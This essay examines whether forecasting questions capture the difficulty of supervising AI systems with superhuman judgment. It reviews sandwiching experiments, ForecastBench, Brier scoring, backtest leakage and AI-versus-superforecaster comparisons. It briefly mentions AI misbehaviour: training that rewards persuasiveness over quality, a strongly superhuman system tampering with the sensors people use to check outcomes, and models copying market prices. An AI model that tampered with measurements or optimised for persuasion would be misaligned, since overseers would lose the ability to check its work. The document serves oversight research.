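# Do Forecasting Questions Capture the Difficulty of Supervising Superhuman Judgment?

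## The supervision problem and the parts of a forecasting question

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how weaker supervisors can judge or train AI systems more capable than themselves. In the cases that matter, the supervisors are people, although many experiments use a small AI model instead. A forecasting question is a question about a future event with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer, for example whether a central bank will raise its interest rate before the end of March. Forecasters answer with a probability. Such questions are tempting for practising oversight because nobody knows the answer when they are asked, so the supervisor is truly ignorant of it, and the experimenters can still find out later who was right.

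Forecasting questions are meant as practice for supervising future AI systems with superhuman judgment, meaning conclusions on uncertain matters that are reliably better than those of the best people or teams available. Whether the questions are good practice depends on what makes such systems hard to supervise.

### Advice that the supervisor cannot judge

Suppose a laboratory has money for one of three research programmes and asks an AI model to choose. The model recommends the second and gives four pages of reasons, which its supervisor, an able researcher, finds persuasive. But if the model understands the field better than she does, it could probably have written a persuasive case for either of the others. Waiting for results will not help her much, because the chosen programme may take five years to produce anything and nobody will see what the other two would have produced.

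*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists steering research among its hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for a good answer, so reasonable experts may disagree. This alone does little harm. Nobody can write down the exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet people recognise buses well. Supervision becomes hard when human judgment on a fuzzy task is also systematically wrong. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. They widely accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up.

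Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) can rely on the same correction, because if a dangerous system is mistakenly judged safe, a company could deploy it before anyone notices the error.

Training can make supervision harder. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. This works when the raters judge well, but when they judge badly, the errors they fail to notice survive, and further training selects for those errors more strongly. So the supervisor with the four persuasive pages can't treat their persuasiveness as even a rough sign of quality, because training may have optimised the model to be persuasive.

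### Sandwiching

For a long time researchers had no obvious way to experiment on this, because no AI system was better than people at anything fuzzy. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her motivating example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 was trained on so much medical text that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it only continued a text as a random internet user might. The problem was how people who knew less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

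Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgments, using whatever help researchers can devise. She suggested that people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or that people fluent in only one of two languages might supervise a translation model.

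*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, turns the idea into an experimental design. Non-experts supervise a model that has most of the knowledge the task needs but does not reliably use it well. They work without any expert help, including reference books, until they say they are satisfied. Experts then check the result, and if they find fault, the researchers revise the method and start again. The researchers hope to develop a method that works on the first attempt, for use when there are no experts to consult.

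In the first experiment, participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of exam questions from school to professional level. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
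|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone on both sets, which is encouraging. The confidence figures are less so. On 84 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached 99%, the highest confidence the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Someone that overconfident should not supervise anything important.

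The experiment also took shortcuts, which Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. It used an existing answer key in place of experts. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they did not face the hardest part of the real problem, which is deciding without feedback whether to trust their method. The experimenters also left two of the ten participants out of the results because those two, working unaided, had outscored the model (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). The model was weak enough that it was hard to hire people who reliably did worse than it.

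Once a system is better than every available expert, nobody is left to check the non-experts' work. Cotra anticipated this problem in an appendix, using the example of a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. She noted that recognising a good outcome is usually easier than producing one, especially after some time has passed. She therefore suggested comparing a model trained on the judgments of assisted analysts with one trained on which shares had risen over a year, so that hindsight replaces the experts as the check. She recommended this only for research, because a strongly superhuman system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes, and because she thought that relying on outcomes in training would postpone the real problem instead of giving people practice at solving it.

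### What a test task needs

A task that stands in for the supervision of superhuman judgment has to meet four requirements.

1. The supervisor does not know the answer.
2. The system is better at the task than the supervisor.
3. Someone can check the answer later.
4. The task resembles the judgments that matter.

Experimenters can easily make a judge ignorant. Many experiments on scalable oversight use debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes several that gave the debaters an advantage by showing them a text that the judge could not read. Others used larger models as debaters than as judges, and the paper's own experiments gave a calculator to the debaters only. Giving the judge the text or the calculator would mostly remove the judge's disadvantage,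 but nobody can give the supervisor in the laboratory the judgment she lacks.

The size of the skill gap, the difference in accuracy between the system and its supervisor, also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight protocols in four games and found that every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. So a method that works on a task with a small gap may fail when the gap is large.

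A wide gap also makes oversight hard to measure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever answer the model gives. They argue that, with today's fairly truthful models, this protocol would score higher on judge accuracy than any genuine oversight method, even though it provides no oversight. Similarly, a supervisor who copies a strong AI forecaster's probabilities gets the same score but learns nothing about how to catch its errors.

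Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in task for checking. The first, which comes from Cotra, is a task that a domain expert can judge but a non-expert cannot. The second uses completed research whose results came out after the model's training data ends, so the answer exists but is not in that data. A forecasting question goes further, because its answer does not yet exist when the question is asked.

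The resemblance requirement causes the most trouble, as the game of Go shows. Go easily meets the other three requirements, because top professionals do not know the best move, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero beats every human player, and the end of the game settles who won. The program probably also makes moves that top professionals could not reliably recognise as good. Cotra nevertheless ruled Go out as an interesting case, because winning and losing give a precise training signal and nobody needs to judge the moves. Her rule of thumb was that the more obvious the training signal, the less a project counts.

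Forecasting questions have much the same weakness as Go here, because they also end in a yes or no that a computer can use as a training signal. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their benchmark, since the mechanisms that do well on it may do so only in domains where true answers are available. A question needs an answer that someone can check, but it should also resemble the judgments that most need oversight, and those are the hardest to check. A defender of forecasting can reply that the check comes late. A supervisor who has to decide today on a question that resolves in six months is in a similar position to the researcher with her three programmes, even though the answer will be known later.

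### One question, from wording to score

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that generates forecasting questions automatically and scores both AI models and people on them. One of its templates concerns whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's figure by a given date. The figures come from ACLED, a global conflict database.

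If ACLED had recorded 20 protests this month (an invented number), the threshold would be 22. The question now has an event, a threshold, a source that settles it and a date, and each part removes something a judge would otherwise have to decide. "Will unrest in Niger get worse?" would be closer to what a diplomat wants to know, but two people reading the same newspapers three months from now could disagree about the answer.

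The forecaster next states a probability by the due date. For questions built from databases like ACLED, ForecastBench asks for probabilities at eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. When each date arrives, the benchmark's software looks up the latest ACLED figure and settles the question, with an outcome of 1 if the count has reached 22 and 0 if it has not. This step, called resolution, does not take the forecaster's reasons into account, so a lucky guess and a good analysis get the same score if they give the same probability.

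Even with this procedure, the answer depends on ACLED's definitions of a protest, and a later correction can change it because the benchmark follows the latest available data. Other ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Until one of these questions resolves, the benchmark scores each forecast against another judgment, the previous day's crowd forecast on the site.

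The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in the *Monthly Weather Review*. For one question it is the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o:

Brier score = (f − o)²

The Brier score for a set of questions is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the protests will reach the threshold scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they don't. Someone with no idea who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. In ForecastBench's first human survey, the median forecast scored 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, who are selected for their top records in forecasting tournaments.

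The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but states f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on f, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so stating anything other than p makes the expected score worse.

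If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, reporting 80% gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, while reporting either 100% or 60% gives a worse score of 0.20. This is a large part of the appeal of forecasting for oversight, because human approval can reward a model for sounding more certain than it has grounds to be, while the Brier score penalises this on average.

### The question and the main doubts

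The answer to a forecasting question is unknown when the forecast is made and can be checked later, and the forecast can be scored in a way that rewards honesty. But there are four main reasons to doubt that forecasting questions also capture what makes superhuman judgment hard to supervise.

A good score may reflect calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) more than insight. If protests in Niger jump by 10% in one month out of ten, a forecaster who knows nothing else about Niger can answer 10% every month and expect a Brier score of 0.09. It would be strange to call this superhuman judgment, or to say that learning to supervise it teaches much.

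Chance also makes forecasts hard to judge. The honest 80% forecaster above expects a score of 0.16 and cannot improve on it if 80% was the best estimate anyone could have made. When such a forecast fails and scores 0.64, the supervisor cannot tell from that one result whether the forecaster reasoned badly or was unlucky.

Forecasts also differ from advice in form. A forecast on a yes-or-no question is one number, while the advice on three research programmes included an account of the alternatives, a view of what the laboratory should care about and four pages of argument. Skill at judging whether 70% is too high may not carry over to finding an error in such an argument.

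Much of the advice people will want from very capable systems is conditional, or concerns matters that no event ever settles. The laboratory wants to know what will happen if it funds the second programme, but it will observe the outcome of at most one of its three options. Whether the programme was worth funding is a further question, and no database will ever contain the answer.

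## Answers that nobody knows when the question is asked

In an ordinary sandwiching experiment, someone already knows the answers. Bowman and colleagues, for instance, used the published answers to MMLU and QuALITY. Having the answers in advance is convenient but causes three problems.

A model's training data may include the answers to a benchmark. MMLU, for example, is on the internet, and language models learn from text on the internet, so a model may remember an answer that it seems to work out. Supervising a model that remembers the answers isn't much like supervising one whose judgment is better than the supervisor's.

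The designers' expectations can also influence the task, because people who know the answers choose the questions and decide what help the participants get. If the method fails on a question, it is tempting to conclude that the question was flawed.

Finally, the test cannot measure knowledge beyond what experts know. Physicists setting an exam in 1880 would have marked down a student who denied that the aether existed. Similarly, a system that knew better than today's experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them, and a supervisor who had rightly learned to trust the system would seem to have failed.

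A question about a future event avoids all three problems. Nobody can have published the outcome, the designers can't fit the task to an answer they don't know, and the answer doesn't depend on what experts believe. The outcome can also still be used to score AI systems once they match the best people. They may already have done so on one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

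Forecasting also creates a more realistic kind of ignorance than many debate experiments do by hiding a text from the judge. A forecasting system and its supervisor can read the same news, so if the system does better, it has found better evidence or judged the evidence better.

### How ForecastBench keeps the answers hidden

Earlier forecasting benchmarks used questions that had already resolved. "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" is a fair question for a model whose training data ends before the end of 2023, but a model trained on later data may have seen the answer. Karger and colleagues add that the training cutoff is often only an estimate, because later stages of training can bring in newer information, and that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their models' scores.

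ForecastBench uses only questions that have no known answer when the forecasts are due. Every night, software updates a bank of questions from nine sources, four of them prediction markets or forecasting sites and five of them databases. In the original design, it drew 1,000 questions from the bank every two weeks. Half of these paired two ordinary questions and asked for the probability of each combination of answers. Teams running AI models received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which made it impractical to answer them by hand. The organisers also gave 200 of the same questions to superforecasters and the general public, with the same due date, so that people and models were forecasting from the same point in time.

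Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes that there is "no risk of training contamination". This is right about the outcomes, but good estimates of them may still be public. A prediction market's price, for example, is a forecast that a model can copy. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes ForecastBench's managers, who report that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but these figures come from the benchmark's managers.

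Copying the market price seems hard to improve on. By August 2026 ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and Dominus (2026) found none that beat the market price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. A supervisor can look up the price herself, so she would learn little from overseeing a system that repeats it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, propose that ambitious benchmarks show models the market price and score them on how much they improve on it.

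The designers of a forecasting benchmark still decide which questions it includes, even though they can't choose the answers. Half of ForecastBench's original question bank, 3,220 of 6,435 questions, came from ACLED. ForecastBench limits ACLED's influence by drawing the same number of questions from each source, but developers can still prepare for its databases and templates, which are now public.

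### Training on outcomes

The outcomes of events can be used to train a forecaster as well as to grade one. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, in this way. The events had already happened by the time of training, so the researchers had to recreate the position of a forecaster who did not yet know the outcomes.

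1. Software collects news articles published up to a cutoff time and throws out those without a clear date. From these articles alone, it generates a yes-or-no question about an event expected to resolve after the cutoff.
2. The model sees the question and articles from before the cutoff. It reasons about them and ends with a probability. It does this four times independently.
3. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and decides whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts, and training does not change it. The researchers discard questions that it cannot settle with high confidence.
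4. Each forecast p earns a reward of ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not.
5. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the four attempts from each one. It then makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

The reward in step 4 is the logarithmic score. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Suppose the four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event does not happen. The rewards are −0.92, −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, averaging −1.51. Relative to that average, the 60% forecast gets +0.59 and the 90% forecast gets −0.79, so training moves the model away from whatever reasoning led it to 90%. That reasoning may have been sound and the outcome a fluke, so the method needs many events.

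Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested on questions dated February 2025 or later, 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 generated in the same way as the training questions. Calibration error in the table measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from how often the events happened, and lower is better in every column.

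| Model | Metaculus, Brier score | Metaculus, calibration error | Generated questions, Brier score | Generated questions, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

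The trained model beat a model about seven times its size on both sets, and the improvement carried over to questions written by people. But it improved from a low baseline, since the untrained model hardly beat the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% scores. The comparison also included no human forecasters, so we cannot tell from these results whether the trained model would forecast better than its supervisor.

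The method matters for oversight because the reward depends on what later happens. When there is no answer key, developers often have another AI model grade the answers. That judge reads the same evidence as the forecaster, so it may make the same mistakes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) describes a mistake the two could easily share. When a large institution announces a plan and the question is whether it will act within three months, the answer is almost always no. A forecaster and a judge who both took the announcement at face value would agree and both be wrong. Waiting three months to see whether the institution acted would correct the forecaster.

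Gemini's role in step 3 differs because it works from evidence that did not exist at the forecast date. It also never reads the forecaster's reasoning, so training can't teach the forecaster to persuade it. If Gemini gets an outcome wrong, the error adds noise to training but doesn't reward the forecaster for anything it wrote. This removes one of the main worries about using human approval as a training signal, at least for questions that events can settle.

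### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow. A new system needs 50 days to reach ForecastBench's main leaderboard. Most developers therefore also use backtesting, which means testing on past events while trying to restrict the model to what people knew at the time. Nobody knows the answer to a question about a future event, but in backtesting the experimenters have to hide the answer from the model, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which this fails.

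Search results are the most obvious leak. A forecaster needs to look things up, so developers restrict its search engine to pages from before the question opened, but later information can still get through. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, with results limited to January–September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

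Even correctly dated pages can reveal information about later events, because a present-day search engine selects and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

Examples like these are common. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and collected about 100 pages for each using Google's date filter. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

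The leaks greatly improved the scores. El Lahib and colleagues gave an AI model different sets of pages for 93 questions, and its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. They had picked these questions because a page revealed the answer to each, so the average effect on a benchmark would be smaller. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, so searching had helped it almost only by finding the answers.

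Some leaks contain no fact that a filter could catch. One question, opened in October 2021, asked whether there would be a war between the US and Iran by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that mentioned no such war.

Question selection can leak the answer even if the model doesn't search for it. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 includes the question in a test because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved as "no". A model that knows the test date can deduce this without knowing that she died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another allowed a similar deduction. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed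 by the test date.

Questions written from later news have a related fault. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. (The dataset also includes altered versions of questions with the opposite answer, which help only in part.)

The third kind of leak comes from training cutoffs, the dates when models' training data supposedly ends. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met on 15 November. This evidence isn't conclusive, because newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October and the model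 could have guessed the date. Paleka and colleagues recommend allowing a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a strict limit as long as nobody adds newer facts to the model's instructions.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't help much. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models being unable to judge reliably when they learned something. The paper instead proposes breaking the model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and basing the forecast only on claims that pass.

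El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen collections of pages saved before the outcome. This is the most reliable remedy for pages that change, although they did not test it. But a forecaster confined to a small collection can't follow up its own ideas as it would in real use, and some leakage can remain if a present-day search engine ranks the saved pages.

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, let models search the live web but have an AI model remove every result that reveals the answer or is dated after the question was asked. With this filter, the scores of five models on 61 past questions fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-5.4 fell from 64 to 33. Some of the fall may come from excessive filtering, because the filtering model knows the true answer and sometimes removes a legitimate early article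 that pointed towards it. This makes the test harder than the original question was. Still, scores under the filter correlated strongly with scores on live questions.

Filters miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed a filter and found leaks in 1.37% of them. A forecaster may read dozens of results per question. If leaks were spread evenly, one that read 50 would see at least one leak about half the time, though many of these leaks would be irrelevant to the question.

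The same doubts apply to training on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues relied on publishers' dates to keep later information from their model. But El Lahib and colleagues found a page that listed its last update as 2020 yet described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Live questions avoid this problem, so they are better evidence when they disagree with tests on past questions.

### Questions that resolve wrongly

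Even on a live question, someone has to decide what happened. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, cancelling them without an answer, usually because the wording was ambiguous or the data never appeared. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested whether AI systems could do better. Their agents wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, and other agents resolved them in January 2026. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average.

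The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and from this Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%. They take this as evidence that their questions are better than Metaculus's, but the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates may be the same. The automatic resolver recorded the wrong answer for two questions and settled two others that it should have annulled.

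Much of the trouble comes from having to prove that something did not happen. A lack of news stories is enough to rule out a US attack on Greenland. But one question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list by the end of the year, and a lack of news stories can't settle that. The agents got it wrong because they did not work through the list. About 70% of the questions resolved as "no", so this kind of proof is often needed.

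Wrong resolutions also weaken the incentive for honesty. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for predicting what the resolver will record, which is usually but not always what happened. If the resolver records 2% of outcomes incorrectly, a forecaster who is 99% sure of an event has a 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 97% chance of a recorded "yes", and gets the best expected score by stating 97%. The distortion is small here, but it is largest for the most confident forecasts, where a system with superhuman judgment might be most useful.

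The usual way to prevent bad resolutions is to discard unclear questions in advance. FutureSearch's agents drafted 14,073 questions, and a question was kept only if it got the top grade for clarity and passed other checks. "Will the second research programme turn out to be worth the money?" would have been discarded. The filter makes the answers trustworthy by removing the vagueness that makes advice hard to supervise.

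If nobody knows the outcome when a question is asked, the answer does not depend on the supervisor, the experimenters or current expert opinion. The same is true of a future roll of a fair die, but practising on dice would not teach anyone to supervise an adviser. Whether a forecasting question resembles the judgments that need oversight depends on its subject, and on whether the system can judge that subject better than its supervisor can.

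## Whether AI forecasters are now better than their supervisors

An experiment on supervision needs a system that does the task better than the person supervising it. A year ago, no AI forecaster met this requirement if the supervisors were top forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters still outperformed every model on ForecastBench. AI systems have since caught up or nearly caught up, depending on the test, and people in the field disagree about whether the tests are fair.

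### The claim of parity

In early July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander announced in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that AI had reached the top of forecasting, relying partly on what startup founders had told him about their trading profits. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published more careful figures showing that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and xAI and Google DeepMind also had systems in the group.

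Cassi's system splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then forecast, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The p-value for the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for DeepMind's. None is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But this doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss real differences.

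Half of ForecastBench consists of database questions and half of market questions. AI systems matched superforecasters on the database questions in May, and by July, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. The Institute called this a significant development, though language models are well suited to looking up long data series and working out how often something happens. It considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because they more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first named system to do so.

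Early rankings can reverse. In March, four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but Good Judgment pointed out that only one still did by mid-April.

The Institute cautioned that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every month, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It added that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the biggest of these problems, but no results had appeared by 4 December 2026.

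### Human forecasts from 2024

The superforecasters and the newer AI systems have not answered a single question in common. ForecastBench compares them by adjusting for difficulty. For market questions the adjustment is simple, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed it from the benchmark's code:

Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

The adjusted score is a forecaster's score minus the score of the market price on the day the forecast was due, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market. Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. They scored 0.0830 on these and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is slightly better at −0.0220, but on different and later questions. The 95% interval is −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and −0.0354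 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. These overlap too much to show which is better.

ForecastBench publishes the scores on a scale called the Brier Index, where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50. It adds the average market Brier score C to the adjusted score, takes the square root and subtracts the result from 1:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

In August 2026, C was 0.0769, which gives an index of 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The superforecasters' index had been 80.3 in April. They made no forecasts in between, but their index fell because C rose as the pool of questions got harder. The drop between the April and August leaderboards is therefore not evidence that the superforecasters got worse.

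Subtracting the market's score is fair only if a forecaster's performance relative to the market does not depend on the kind of question, but Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the price is near 50% than when the market is almost certain. The superforecasters' mix of questions happened to give them no advantage from this, and correcting for the mix moves their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

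Good Judgment's stronger objections concern how the humans worked. In *Not So Fast*, the company complains that the Institute compares constantly improving machines with individuals who worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. Its superforecasters normally work in teams, and the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials found that teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment adds that participants had many questions and little time. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company uses at least 16 for even a basic client job.

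The company has a business interest in the result and holds "Superforecaster" as a trademark. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its chief executive, Hatch, writes that the professionals on Metaculus are not superforecasters. He calls for a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and says no AI laboratory has accepted.

I would still expect most of these objections to be right about the best human performance, whoever makes them.

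 2024 forecasts from people working alone probably understate what a practised team would achieve now. A supervisor, however, is seldom a practised team. The baseline is also generous to the humans in one respect, which a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update raised on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is the median of a group, and a group's median is usually more accurate than any one of its members, while many AI entries are single models. (Cassi's is not.)

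### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus has run something close to the contest Hatch wants, though with its own professionals, called Pros, who have strong records on the site. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 season, in which ten Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of ten bots. It had chosen these bots for their scores on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

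The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the outcome that occurred and p is the probability the Pros gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The third column below converts each season's average back into a ratio of probabilities, which is only approximate because some questions ask for a number.

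| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the Pros' | Statistically significant lead for Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 82% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Its p-value is 0.935, which is far from statistically significant and implies that the data are consistent with a true lead of roughly six points for either side. The Pros' long winning streak is intact, but the summer result is little evidence that they are still better than the AI forecasters. Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's Pros had led by a large margin in every competition, but it was describing the seasons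 up to mid-2025.

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but their average lead was near zero because the bots won by larger margins when they won.

The team's score also depends on which bots are included. The combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08 against the Pros, no better than the top ten bots scored in 2024. Someone who picks an AI forecaster at random shouldn't expect it to match professionals. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude lag the specialised systems by about six months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

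On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and machines, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reported. Hundreds of people and bots had entered, forecasting such things as the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner and says he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

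A win in the Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions all resolve within four months. The Cup also awards the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can check the news every hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its writer works with the forecasting startup Preseen.

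### Borrowed judgment

A system can forecast well by relying on someone else's good forecast. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price on its market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts barely differed from that price.

Dominus calculated how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own simple models twice on identical questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. The models typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than the 50 for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models typically did worse than the price they were given.

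This score of 70.9 is the "copier line" of the title. In August, 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard scored at or below it. Superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

In Dominus's stricter test, none of the 527 forecasters beat the market after correction for the number of tests, and 442 did significantly worse. The test used the market price on the day the forecast was due, ten days newer than the price in the prompt, so it is a little harsher than a comparison with the price the forecasters saw. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to use the uncorrected results for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human reference,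 but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out for its high rank on much of the same data.

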